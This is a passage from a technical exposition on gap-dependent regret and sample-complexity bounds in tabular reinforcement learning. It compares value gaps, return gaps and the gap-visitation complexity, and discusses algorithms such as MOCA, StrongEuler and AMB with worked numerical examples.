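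Value gaps are still the right measure when some optimal policy visits every state with positive probability. For this case, Dann and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs well on all problems has regret of at least about log K times the sum of 1/Δ over the wrong actions. The result assumes Gaussian rewards with variance 1/2 and optimal values below 1. The two-step example meets the condition on states because the optimal policy reaches s2 in one episode out of a hundred. With such rewards, the lower bound is 17.5 log K, of which 10 log K comes from s2. The low probability of reaching s2 doesn't reduce its share, because the learner still needs about log K/0.1² tries of a2 there, and each loses 0.1.

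If the motorway never closed, a1 would always lead to s1, and the optimal policy would never reach s2. For deterministic transitions like these, Dann and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends, for each action that no optimal policy takes, on the loss of the best policy that takes it. For these actions, the lower bound matches the return-gap upper bound up to a factor of H². The upper bound can also include many actions that optimal policies take, which the lower bound leaves out, so the two bounds can still differ greatly.

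They also tested the argument by running UCBVI on a deterministic three-step problem. They kept the loss from the first mistake at 0.5 and varied a smaller gap that mattered only after that mistake, down to about 0.0014. In the smallest version of the problem, regret showed no clear dependence on the smaller gap over 500,000 episodes, with five runs per setting. In a version with 251 actions at the start, regret was lower than the theory suggests, so the return-gap bound probably overstates how regret grows with the number of states and actions.

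### Return gaps for identifying a policy

To identify a policy, the learner has to show that the alternatives are worse, so a natural measure is the loss of the best alternative that takes a given action. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, call this the deterministic return gap:

Δ_h^det(s,a) = V_1^⋆ − max_π V_1^π,

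where the maximum is over policies that take a in s at step h. It is the smallest policy gap among those policies. For deterministic transitions, it takes only one extra pass through the problem to compute. Working forwards from the start gives the largest reward that can be collected on the way to s, and adding Q_h^⋆(s,a) gives the value of the best policy that takes a there.

In a problem with random transitions, the same formula applies if the maximum includes every policy that takes the action with positive probability. But the result can then be very small. In the example, it is 0.001 for a2 in s2, because the best policy that takes this action reaches s2 in only 1% of episodes.

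A learner can detect such a mistake more easily by looking at the rewards it gets from s2 onwards, where the loss is 0.1. This is the idea behind the conditional return gap, which Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, define as

Δ_h^cond(s,a) = min_π max_{ℓ,s′} [V_ℓ^⋆(s′) − V_ℓ^π(s′)].

The minimum is again over policies that take a in s at step h with positive probability, and the maximum is over the steps and states that π can reach. So each policy's loss is measured from the state where it is largest. To rule out an action, the learner has to rule out every policy that uses it, and the policy with the smallest such loss is the hardest to rule out.

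The table lists the gaps for all six choices in the example. Its last three columns differ even though they all measure losses along whole policies.

| State and action | Value gap | Effective gap | Return gap (Dann and colleagues) | Deterministic return gap | Conditional return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 | 0 | 0.396 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, a2 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| s1, a1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
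| s1, a2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| s2, a1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, a2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The gaps differ most in the row for a1 in s2. The value gap is zero because a1 is optimal there, and the deterministic and conditional return gaps are zero because the optimal policy sometimes takes it. The effective gap is 0.1 because the learner has to sample a1 to find out that it beats a2. The return gap is 0.198 because its definition counts only visits after a mistake. The only mistake that can come before taking a1 in s2 is choosing a2 in s0, which lowers the expected return by 0.396, or 0.198 per step.

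The conditional return gap is never smaller than the value gap. Any policy that takes a in s gets at most Q_h^⋆(s,a) from there on, so its loss measured from s is at least Δ_h(s,a). It is also never smaller than the deterministic return gap, because the starting state is one of the states in the maximum. With deterministic transitions, a policy's loss from any later state is part of its loss from the start, so

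Δ_h(s,a) ≤ Δ_h^det(s,a) = Δ_h^cond(s,a).

With random transitions, the deterministic return gap can be smaller than the value gap, as it is for a2 in both s1 and s2.

The return gap of Dann and colleagues is also never smaller than the value gap, and when it is positive, it is at least Δ_min/H. If transitions are deterministic and no optimal policy takes the action, it lies between Δ^det/H and Δ^det. Tirinzoni and colleagues state that Δ^det is H times the return gap in deterministic problems, but this omits the maximum with the value gap in the original definition. For the wrong action at the first decision point in the formal example, Δ^det and the return gap both equal c.

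In their paper on optimistic learning, Tirinzoni and colleagues report no clear relationship between the conditional return gap and Dann and colleagues' return gap. Either can be larger. For a1 in s2, the return gap is 0.198 and the conditional return gap is zero. For the wrong action at the second decision point in the formal example, the return gap is (c + g)/2 and the conditional return gap is c + g.

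### Ties between optimal actions

Suppose a2 in s2 also had a mean reward of 0.5, so both actions there were optimal. The value gap of a2 in s2 would fall from 0.1 to zero. The minimum gap ignores zeros, so it would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The return gap of a2 in s2 would rise from 0.1 to 0.198, since the only mistake the learner could make before taking it would be choosing a2 in s0. But the effective gaps of both actions in s2 would fall from 0.1 to zero. So would the conditional return gap of a2 in s2 and the smallest policy gap among the alternatives to the chosen optimal policy.

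Switching between equally good actions adds no regret. But a learner that must return an exactly optimal policy may never be able to stop when actions are tied, because it can't distinguish a tie from a very small difference. Many results on exact identification therefore assume that there are no ties, or at least none that matter.

Kone and Jamieson assume a unique optimal policy. Taken literally, this rules out any problem where the optimal policy leaves some state with more than one action unvisited, because changing the action in that state gives another policy with the same value. For their lower bound on exact identification, Al-Marjani and colleagues assume only that all optimal policies visit the same states and take the same actions with the same probabilities. This allows ties in states that no optimal policy reaches.

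This distinction also matters for the policy gap. Al-Marjani and colleagues define the minimum policy gap over all deterministic policies other than one chosen optimal policy, so it is zero whenever there are several optimal policies. If the motorway never closed, a mistake in s2 would not lower the expected return, and the minimum policy gap would be zero even though all the value gaps of a2 were positive. Dann and colleagues call a policy optimal only if it acts optimally in every state, so they would count only one optimal policy in that case.

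Ties can still increase regret bounds. Zhang, Xue and Zheng describe two recent bounds that, ignoring factors of H and logarithms, add |Z|/Δ_min to the sum of 1/Δ over wrong actions, where Z is a set of optimal actions. For the algorithm AMB, Z contains the optimal actions only in states that have more than one, so it is empty in the original example and contains two actions if s2 has a tie. For UCB-Hoeffding, Z contains every optimal action, so the bound includes this term even without ties. Dann and colleagues show that, when there are several optimal policies, an optimistic algorithm can have about S times more regret than necessary, even with deterministic transitions.

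If every action in every state is optimal, no value gap is positive, so Δ_min is undefined. Zhang, Xue and Zheng exclude this case, as papers on gap-dependent regret generally do, because every policy is optimal and regret is always zero. For identification, this case is the flat MDP, which requires the most samples.

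## Adding the cost of reaching each state

An action's gap determines how many samples of it a learner needs, but an online learner can sample an action only when an episode reaches its state. If each episode reaches a state with probability w, one visit takes 1/w episodes on average, and n visits take n/w. In the two-step example, a driver who always takes the motorway (a1 in s0) ends up on the side roads (s2) once in a hundred trips, so each sample from s2 takes 100 episodes on average. A driver who takes the side roads from the start (a2 in s0) gets a sample from s2 on every trip. The reachability W_h(s) is the highest probability with which any policy is in state s at step h, so a visit to s at step h takes at least 1/W_h(s) episodes on average under any policy.

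### Dividing episodes between states

At step 2 of the example, the learner faces two separate bandits, one in s1 with gap 0.2 and one in s2 with gap 0.1. Leaving out constants and log(1/δ), it needs 1/0.2² = 25 samples of each action in s1 and 1/0.1² = 100 samples of each action in s2. It therefore needs to visit s1 50 times and s2 200 times.

Suppose a proportion x of the learner's episodes reaches s1 and the rest reach s2. The learner then needs 50/x episodes to collect enough samples from s1 and 200/(1 − x) to collect enough from s2, and the total it needs is the larger of the two. That total is smallest when the two are equal, at x = 0.2, where both are 250. The learner gets this split by taking a1 in s0 in about 20.2% of episodes, because one in a hundred of those episodes goes to s2.

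| Share of episodes with a1 in s0 | Share reaching s1 | Share reaching s2 | Cost of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 1% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 396 |
| 20.2% | 20% | 80% | 250 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

To convert 250 into a number of episodes, we can use Hoeffding's inequality again and allow each state half of the error probability δ. Each action then needs 2 ln(8/δ)/Δ² samples, which multiplies the 250 by about 10 for δ = 0.05. A learner that knew the gaps and the best split in advance would need about 2,500 episodes. A learner with low regret behaves roughly as in the first row of the table, which can make it slow to identify a good policy.

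Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, study the allocation problem on its own. Suppose a learner must collect c_h(s,a) visits to each combination of state, action and step. They prove that the learner needs on average at least

(1 − δ) · min_π max_{s,a,h} c_h(s,a) / w_h^π(s,a)

episodes, where w_h^π(s,a) is the visitation probability. The bound holds even for a learner that knows all the transition probabilities. It still has to travel to the states, and knowing the way doesn't remove that cost.

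### The gap-visitation complexity

Wagenmaker and colleagues combine gaps and visitation probabilities in a single measure, the gap-visitation complexity:

C(M, ε) = Σ_h min_π max_{s,a} (1/w_h^π(s,a)) · min{ 1/Δ̃_h(s,a)², W_h(s)²/ε² } + H²|OPT(ε)|/ε².

Here Δ̃ is the effective gap, and π ranges over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, like the 20/80 mix in the example. The sum over steps is the elimination cost, which accounts for the samples the learner uses to discard clearly bad actions. The last fraction is the refinement cost, which accounts for the samples it uses to choose well among the actions that remain.

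Without the term W_h(s)²/ε², the elimination cost is the calculation from the example, repeated at every step. The learner needs about 1/Δ̃² samples of each action, and each sample takes about 1/w episodes to collect. It picks the exploration policy that minimizes the number of episodes needed for the state-action pair that needs the most. The measure multiplies the squared gap in a state by the probability of reaching that state. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that an earlier measure by Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, for problems with discounted rewards, multiplies the smallest visitation probability by the smallest squared gap, even when the two belong to different states.

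The term W_h(s)²/ε² limits the number of samples needed in states that are hard to reach. A loss of x in state s lowers the value of a policy by at most W_h(s)·x, so the learner can tolerate a loss of about ε/W_h(s) there. Detecting a gap of that size takes W_h(s)²/ε² samples. Collecting each sample takes at least 1/W_h(s) episodes, so the total is about W_h(s)/ε² episodes, which falls as the state becomes harder to reach.

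The table shows both parts for one action with gap 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and H = 2, assuming that the learner explores only for the sake of this state:

| Reachability of the state | Episodes to detect the gap, 1/(WΔ̃²) | Episodes to reach tolerance, W/ε² | Elimination cost | Refinement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 40,000 |

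The number of episodes needed to eliminate an action is largest, at 1/(εΔ̃), when the state's reachability equals ε/Δ̃. It is smaller for states that are easier to reach, because they yield samples faster, and for states that are harder to reach, because mistakes there matter less.

The refinement cost is cruder. It adds H²/ε² episodes for each combination of state, action and step in the set OPT(ε), however easy or hard the state is to reach. This set contains every combination with W_h(s)·Δ̃_h(s,a) ≤ 3ε. The learner may not be able to eliminate these actions, and each one can add a loss of about ε to the final policy. Over many states and steps, these losses could add up to much more than ε, so the learner has to sample the actions further. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that this cost can dominate the total, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

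In the two-step example at ε = 0.01, OPT(ε) is empty because the smallest value of W_h(s)·Δ̃_h(s,a), which is 0.1 for the actions in s2, exceeds 3ε = 0.03. Every episode visits s0, so step 1 contributes 2/0.396² ≈ 13. Step 2 contributes 250, for a total of about 263, compared with 480,000 from the worst-case formula H³SA/ε².

A looser tolerance can increase the measure. At ε = 0.05, the two actions in s2 enter OPT(ε) and add 3,200, for a total of about 3,460. A learner that can accept a loss of 0.05 gets a smaller leading term by setting ε = 0.03. Loosening the tolerance can't make the problem itself harder, so the extra 3,200 comes from the method of analysis.

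Adding up the episodes needed for each step also overstates the total, because one episode supplies a sample at every step. The 250 episodes for step 2 already include about 50 that take a1 in s0 and 200 that take a2, far more than the 6.4 of each that step 1 needs. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann show that the sum over steps can be up to H times the number of episodes needed to cover all steps together.

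### Bandits, contextual bandits and the worst case

With one state and one step, the visitation probabilities depend only on how often the learner picks each action. Up to constant factors, the gap-visitation complexity then becomes Σ_a min{1/Δ̃_a², 1/ε²}, the usual sample complexity of finding a near-optimal action in a bandit.

A contextual bandit has one step and several states, and chance decides which state each episode brings. For example, a clinic that sees different types of patient and picks a treatment for each has no control over who walks in. Here w(s) = W(s) for every policy, and the cost of finding the best action in every state is

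C⋆(M) = max_s (1/W(s)) Σ_{a: Δ(s,a)>0} 1/Δ(s,a)².

The formula takes the maximum over states instead of the sum. If ten types of patient are equally common and one of two treatments is better by 0.1 for each type, the formula gives 10 × 100 = 1,000 visits. Summing over the types would give 10,000, but the clinic learns about all ten types during the same 1,000 visits. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally stated the matching lower bound for contextual bandits, although they consider it obvious.

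The measure also never exceeds the order of H³SA/ε². To prove this, fix a step h and let m(s) be the cost of state s when the learner explores only for its sake:

m(s) = Σ_a min{1/(W_h(s)Δ̃_h(s,a)²), W_h(s)/ε²}.

Suppose the learner has, for each state s, a policy that reaches s with probability W_h(s), and plays these policies in proportion to m(s). Each episode then reaches s with probability at least W_h(s)·m(s)/Σ_s′ m(s′). The learner needs W_h(s)·m(s) samples in s across all actions, so Σ_s′ m(s′) episodes are enough for every state at once. Each m(s) is at most A·W_h(s)/ε² ≤ A/ε², so elimination takes at most SA/ε² episodes per step and HSA/ε² overall. OPT(ε) has at most HSA members, so refinement takes at most H³SA/ε² episodes.

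In the example, mixing one policy aimed at s1 with another aimed at s2 gives 50.5 + 200 = 250.5 for step 2, almost the same as the best split. When a single policy can reach many states in the same run of episodes, as in the clinic, the measure is much smaller than the sum of the m(s).

### How MOCA works

Wagenmaker and colleagues designed an algorithm, MOCA (Monte Carlo Action Elimination), whose cost scales with this measure. It works as follows for a tolerance ε:

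1. Estimate the reachability of every state at every step, to within a factor of 32. Ignore states whose reachability is below about ε/(2H²S). Even the worst behaviour in all of them together costs at most ε/2.
2. Start at the last step and treat each remaining state as a bandit. Sample every action that is still in the running.
3. After each sampled action, play out the rest of the episode with the policy already learned for the later steps. Record the total reward from the sampled action onwards.
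4. Drop every action whose average total is too far below the best one in its state. Then halve the target accuracy, collect about four times as many samples, and repeat until one action remains or the accuracy reaches the order of ε/W_h(s).
5. Choose a remaining action for each state, move back one step, and do the same there.

MOCA runs this procedure with a loose tolerance, then repeats it, halving the tolerance each time. If only one action remains in every state, it stops and returns that policy. Otherwise it continues until it reaches the tolerance the user asked for. In that final run, it samples the remaining actions once more at each step, which accounts for the refinement cost.

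MOCA learns the later steps first, which turns a problem with delayed consequences into a series of bandits. In the example, it first finds that a1 is better in both s1 and s2. It then tries each action in s0 and follows it with a1, so s0 becomes an ordinary bandit with a gap of 0.396. If MOCA chose slightly worse actions at later steps, the gaps it measures differ from the true ones. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the difference is at most ε/W_h(s), which is small enough for the elimination rule to remain reliable.

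MOCA evaluates an action with a Monte Carlo estimate. It plays out the episode and averages the rewards it receives, so it does not need to estimate the transition probabilities.

### Steering exploration with artificial rewards

To sample a state often, MOCA must learn how to reach it. Its subroutine Learn2Explore replaces the real rewards with artificial ones, giving 1 for each state-action pair that MOCA needs to sample at a given step and 0 for everything else. It then runs EULER, an algorithm that Zanette and Brunskill designed for low regret. Under the artificial rewards, low regret means visiting the chosen pairs nearly as often as possible.

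Once a state-action pair has enough visits, Learn2Explore sets its reward to 0 and restarts EULER, which then explores the remaining pairs. Learn2Explore saves every policy it plays. With high probability, rerunning the saved policies gives each pair that had enough visits at least half the required number again, so MOCA can reuse these policies to collect samples. Pairs that don't get enough visits in one round move to the next, which is at least twice as long. The rounds sort the pairs into groups, so that no policy visits group j with total probability above 2^{−j+1}.

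Grouping makes the number of samples grow like S instead of S³, where S is the number of states. If MOCA handled each state separately, it would have to allow for errors adding up over all SH combinations of state and step, so it would need an accuracy about SH times finer in each, which leads to the S³ growth. Grouping avoids this by using the fact that one policy can't visit every state in a group with high probability at the same step.

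In the example, MOCA arrives at the 20/80 split without being given the gaps. It first samples both s1 and s2. After about 25 samples of each action, or 100 episodes, it can discard a2 in s1. The actions in s2 are still too close to separate, so Learn2Explore now rewards only visits to s2, and EULER learns to take a2 in s0. The remaining 75 samples of each action in s2 take 150 more episodes, for a total of 250. MOCA's actual schedule collects fresh data at each accuracy level, which changes the total by a constant factor.

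### MOCA's guarantee

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, MOCA returns an ε-optimal policy after at most

C(M, ε) · H² c_ε log(1/δ) + C_LOT(ε)/ε

episodes. The factor c_ε is a power of log(SAH/ε), and C_LOT is a polynomial in S, A, H, log(1/ε) and log(1/δ).

If every state has a single best action, MOCA can also identify the optimal policy exactly. Once ε falls below a threshold ε⋆, the bound on the number of samples stops growing, because MOCA finds the best action in every state and stops early. The threshold is the smaller of min W_h(s)Δ_h(s,a)/3, over suboptimal actions, and 2H²S·min W_h(s). In the example, counting only the states that can occur at each step, ε⋆ is about 0.033, so the bound is no larger for ε = 0.0001 than for ε = 0.03.

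The factor H² comes from the Monte Carlo estimates. The total reward from one sampled action can be anywhere between 0 and H, and Hoeffding's inequality uses this full range even if the totals vary little. In the worst case, the leading term is H⁵SA/ε², which is H² times the lower bound. For the shop with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this means a billion episodes instead of ten million. Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest using the observed variance of the totals instead of their range, and expect this could reduce the power of H.

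The term C_LOT(ε)/ε accounts for the samples needed to learn how to reach states. It grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε², so it becomes small relative to the leading term on problems where the leading term keeps growing as ε shrinks. In the example, neither term grows once ε is below 0.033, so the number of samples needed to learn to explore doesn't become negligible as ε shrinks further.

Before MOCA collects any samples for comparing actions, it runs Learn2Explore to estimate reachability. With three states, two actions and two steps, the formula for the length of the first exploration round gives about 3.6 × 10¹² episodes, even if the unspecified constant in EULER's regret bound is only 1. The formula for the number of samples in the elimination stage also has a constant of 2¹⁸, about 262,000. So the figure of 263 is useful for comparing problems, but it doesn't predict how long MOCA would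 run as written. Wagenmaker and colleagues say they didn't try to optimize the lower-order terms, and restarting EULER after every success is probably wasteful.

C_LOT contains a factor of log³(1/δ), while the leading term contains only log(1/δ). Kone and Jamieson note that the gap-visitation complexity may therefore no longer dominate the bound when δ is very small. Replacing EULER with StrongEULER would reduce the log³(1/δ) factor to log(1/δ) · log log(1/δ), according to a proof sketch by Wagenmaker and colleagues.

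### A class of problems where the measure is necessary

For one class of problems, Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches MOCA's leading term up to factors of H and logarithms. For any step h, any transitions before it, and any gaps below 1/2 at that step, they construct an MDP with these features in which every wrong action at any other step loses at least 1 and the state stays the same from step h onwards. Nearly all the difficulty is at step h, as long as no state is too hard to reach.

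The change-of-measure argument for bandits implies that a learner that must return the optimal policy needs on average at least log(1/(2.4δ))/(6Δ_h(s,a)²) samples of each wrong action a in state s at step h.

Next, average the visitation probabilities of all the policies that the learner plays before it stops. A single policy that chooses its actions at random can reproduce this average. The expected number of episodes E[τ], multiplied by that policy's visitation probabilities, must therefore meet the sampling requirement for every wrong action at once. This gives

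E[τ] ≥ min_π max_{s,a} log(1/(2.4δ)) / (6 w_h^π(s,a) Δ_h(s,a)²),

where the maximum is over wrong actions. Even a learner that changes its exploration policy after every episode can't beat the best fixed mixture.

The result covers only exact identification, and the gaps in the construction are small at just one step. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a reason to think that the measure isn't the right answer for every MDP.

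### Paying for states that hardly matter

The gap-visitation complexity uses the highest probability that any policy, even a clearly bad one, reaches a state. In the example, W_2(s2) = 1 because a driver can always choose the side roads. But a wrong action in s2 lowers the best policy's value by only 0.001, so at ε = 0.01 a learner could safely return either action there. The measure still includes the 200 samples needed to find the better action, which make up most of its total of 250.

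The learner still needs some data from s2 to know that the side roads are worse than the motorway. Taking a2 in s0 would be better only if the best action in s2 were worth more than 0.9, and its true value is 0.5. Ruling this out takes on the order of 1/0.4² ≈ 6 samples of each action in s2, instead of 100. By this rough count, the number of samples needed for step 2 would fall from 250 to about 63.

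If the motorway never closed, a mistake in s2 would cause no loss, but the gap-visitation complexity would still be about 263. MOCA would still search for the better action in s2 because its analysis bounds the loss in each state using the highest probability of reaching that state under any policy.

The bound for the optimistic algorithm BPI-UCRL uses conditional return gaps instead of value gaps, but the algorithm explores less efficiently than MOCA. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that its bound is smaller than MOCA's on some problems and larger on others.

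Wagenmaker and colleagues propose weighting each state by how often near-optimal policies visit it, instead of by its maximum reachability. They leave the details to future work. Later measures based on policy gaps do something similar.

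## Exploring by optimism, and why low regret can be a poor way to identify a policy

MOCA takes actions it knows to be bad when they lead to states it needs to sample. Most earlier algorithms explore by optimism instead. For every state, action and step, an optimistic learner keeps an estimate Q̄_h(s,a) that is very likely to be at least as large as Q⋆_h(s,a), and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. A learner that models the problem computes these estimates backwards from the last step:

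Q̄_h(s,a) = r̂_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P̂_h(s′|s,a) V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s,a).

Here r̂ and P̂ are averages of the rewards and transitions seen so far, V̄ is the largest Q̄ in a state, and b is a bonus that shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n samples. If the learner picks a bad action because the action's estimated value is too high, the new samples lower the estimate until the learner stops picking it, so regret stays low.

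### Regret bounds based on gaps

In a contextual bandit, optimism gives regret of order log K times the sum of 1/Δ over the wrong actions. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved a similar bound for MDPs. Earlier logarithmic bounds for MDPs held only after a very large number of steps, or grew with the time a learner needs to travel between distant states. The new one holds for any number of episodes K. Up to constants and logarithms of other quantities, the regret of their algorithm, StrongEuler, is at most log K times

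Σ H³/Δ(s,a) + H³ N_opt/Δ_min + H⁴SA·max(S, H),

where the sum runs over wrong actions and N_opt counts the optimal ones.

To derive the bound, Simchowitz and Jamieson define the surplus of an action as the amount by which Q̄_h(s,a) exceeds r_h(s,a) + Σ P_h(s′|s,a) V̄_{h+1}(s′). This is the part of the overestimate that arises at step h and not at later steps. The regret of an episode is at most the expected sum of the surpluses of the actions taken in it.

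An optimistic learner takes a wrong action only if it estimates that action's value to be at least V⋆_h(s). The surplus at this step and the expected overestimate at the next one must then add up to at least Δ. If the surplus is much smaller than Δ/H, later overestimates account for nearly all of the gap, so the proof can attribute the loss to them. Doing this at every step increases the bound on the total loss by only a constant factor, so the proof can set every surplus below Δ/(4H) to zero, which Simchowitz and Jamieson call clipping.

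A surplus is about √(σ²L/n) after n samples, where σ² is the variance of the reward plus the next state's value, and L is a logarithm. It falls below Δ/(4H) after 16H²σ²L/Δ² samples, and the surpluses up to that point add up to about 8Hσ²L/Δ. Since σ² is at most of order H², each wrong action contributes at most order H³L/Δ. Optimal actions have zero gap, so the proof clips their surpluses at Δ_min/(2H) instead, and each contributes at most order H³L/Δ_min.

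The sum over wrong actions is close to necessary. For any set of gaps below H/8, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct an MDP with those gaps at step 1 on which every algorithm with sublinear regret on all problems loses at least on the order of log K · Σ H²/Δ in the long run. The last term of the bound depends on the gaps only through a logarithm, but it can be very large. For a problem of the shop's size, it is 20 million before logarithms. The shop can't lose more than 10 in an episode, so the bound is trivial for at least the first two million episodes.

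### Why optimism pays extra for the smallest gap

In the term N_opt/Δ_min, each optimal action adds as much to the regret bound as the suboptimal action with the smallest gap. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that existing optimistic algorithms incur regret of this order on some problems. Xu, Ma and Du (2021) explain the idea with a simplified two-step problem in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap*.

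At the start, the better action always leads to a state worth 1/2 + Δ_min. The other action leads to one of many equally likely states, each worth 1/2. In all the later states, the wrong action loses at least 1/2, so a learner finds the right one after a few tries. Suppose the other action can lead to 100 states and Δ_min = 0.001.

To learn that the second action is worse at the start, an optimistic learner has to estimate that action's value to within 0.001. The estimate includes the average bonus of the 100 states. Bonuses are all positive, so they don't partly cancel as random errors would. The learner therefore needs a bonus of about 0.001 in each state, which takes about a million visits to each, or 100 million episodes. Each of these episodes loses 0.001, so the total regret is about 100,000.

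A learner that already knows the right action in each of the 100 states can do much better. It takes the second action at the start, acts correctly afterwards, and averages the total reward over episodes. Because it has only one mean to estimate, about a million episodes are enough to get within 0.001, and the regret is about 1,000.

Xu and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called Adaptive Multi-step Bootstrap (AMB). It keeps an upper and a lower limit for every Q⋆ and eliminates actions as in a bandit. Once a state has only one action left, AMB treats that state as decided. To estimate an action's value, it adds the rewards it receives while passing through decided states to an estimated value for the first undecided state. Among the remaining actions, AMB chooses the one with the widest interval. A learner that always chose the highest upper limit would rarely sample the other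 actions, so their intervals would stay too wide for it to eliminate them.

AMB's regret bound replaces N_opt with N_tie, the number of optimal actions in states that have more than one. Every algorithm must have this dependence on some problem, which Xu and colleagues prove using a binary tree with A actions at each leaf. Every leaf action has mean reward 1/2, except one whose mean is slightly higher. Choosing a leaf and an action is then a bandit problem with on the order of SA arms, and the learner has to rule out all but one of them. But the actions at every other leaf are tied, so the sum of 1/Δ includes only the good leaf and the path to it. In a contextual bandit, where the learner can't choose its state, the sum alone is enough to bound the regret.

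### Newer bounds

*Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* reports two errors in AMB. The algorithm caps its estimates at 0 and H in every update, which breaks an equation that the proof needs. The proof also treats the observed rewards and the estimated value as two separate averages, ignoring that the switch from one to the other happens at a random point. The paper's repaired version, Refined AMB, applies the caps elsewhere and restores the bound with N_tie.

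The paper also gives the first bound that depends on individual gaps for UCB-Hoeffding, an optimistic form of Q-learning. Q-learning updates its values directly and doesn't store transition estimates, so its memory grows with S instead of S². The previous gap-dependent bound for this algorithm was of order H⁶SA/Δ_min, because its proof treated all actions alike. The new proof counts optimal and suboptimal actions separately, because the learner takes suboptimal actions only about log K times but can take optimal ones indefinitely.

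*Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the power of H. It analyses MVP, the optimistic algorithm that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had used to reach the worst-case rate for every ε. The earlier analysis allows every step to have a variance of order H², which adds up to H³ over an episode. But the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most of order H² because that reward lies between 0 and H. By weighting the gaps by their variances, Chen and colleagues obtain H²/Δ, or less if the problem is nearly deterministic.

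Their measure of randomness is the largest total variance of an episode given that the learner visits a particular state. They show that averaging the variance over all episodes wouldn't work. In their lower-bound example, the learner rarely reaches the noisy state, so the average variance is small, but over many episodes it reaches that state often enough to incur the full regret there. The lower bound matches the sum over wrong actions up to logarithmic factors, but not the term with N_opt.

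The table compares the four bounds for the two-step example with s0, s1 and s2, and for the problem with 100 equally likely states. The figures leave out constants, log K and terms that don't depend on the gaps.

| Algorithm | Cost of wrong actions | Cost of optimal actions | Two-step example | Problem with 100 equally likely states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongEuler | Σ H³/Δ | H³ N_opt/Δ_min | 380 | 830,000 |
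| MVP | Σ H²/Δ | H² N_opt/Δ_min | 190 | 410,000 |
| UCB-Hoeffding | Σ H⁵/Δ | H⁵ N_opt/Δ_min | 1,520 | 3.3 million |
| Refined AMB | Σ H⁵/Δ | H⁵ N_tie/Δ_min | 560 | 38,000 |

Refined AMB has the smallest bound on the problem designed to hurt optimism, despite the factor H⁵, but not on the two-step example. If H were 10 instead of 2, H⁵ would be 1,000 times H². In the experiments in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, the ranking differed from both. UCB-Hoeffding had the lowest regret of the four Q-learning algorithms tested on randomly generated MDPs with up to 15 states, and Refined AMB beat the original AMB. With so few states, N_opt/Δ_min can have little effect on regret.

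Similar bounds exist for problems with linear features, as *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports.

### Turning low regret into a policy

The usual way to get a policy from a low-regret learner is to return one of its K past policies at random. The 1/δ² in the cost of this method comes from Markov's inequality. If the regret is at most √(CK), the returned policy loses at most √(C/K) on average, so the probability that it loses more than ε is at most

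√(C/K)/ε,

which equals δ when K = C/(ε²δ²). For an algorithm with optimal worst-case regret, C is of order H³SA. In the two-step example with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 192 million episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe a way around the factor 1/δ². The learner returns the whole collection of policies and draws a new one before each episode. With K of order C log(1/δ)/ε², the average loss is then at most ε with probability 1 − δ. But each draw can still be bad, and the PAC guarantee asks for a single policy.

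With a gap-dependent bound, the tolerance appears as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². If the regret is G log K, the average loss is G log K/K, and the same argument requires K/log K = G/(εδ). In the two-step example, every policy other than the best loses at least 0.001, so the learner has to set ε = 0.001 to find the best one. Even if its regret is as low as 17.5 log K, the lower bound of Dann and colleagues for this problem, it needs about 5.4 million episodes, compared with about 2,500 for the best deliberate split of episodes between s1 and s2.

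The learner can't do this calculation, because G depends on gaps it doesn't know. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that on some problems a learner's average regret becomes small long before any PAC algorithm could stop.

### What low-regret learners don't see

A learner can also ignore the policies it played and compute a new one from all its data. This avoids the need for Markov's inequality, but the data may contain very little about some states.

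In the two-step example, a low-regret learner almost always takes a1 in s0, so it collects data from s2 at the slowest rate. It needs about 20,000 episodes to find the better action in s2, compared with 250 for the best deliberate split. Including the factor for δ = 0.05, the figures are about 203,000 and 2,500.

The low-regret learner takes a2 in s0 only about log K/0.396² times, or roughly 80 times in 200,000 episodes, but it needs about 2,000 visits to s2. It loses about 210 in total reward while learning, compared with about 950 for the learner that explores deliberately. If only the final policy matters, though, saving 740 in reward isn't worth 200,000 extra episodes.

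Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this for a family of two-step problems with the same structure. In s0, a1 now pays 1 and leads to s2 with probability p, and a2 pays nothing. The gaps in s1 and s2 are Δ₁ and Δ₂. They assume that the learner's regret is at most C₁K^α + C₂ for some α below 1, and let it compute its final policy from the data in any way it likes. The proof has three steps:

1. To find the better action in s2, the learner needs of order log(1/δ)/Δ₂² visits there, by the bandit lower bound.
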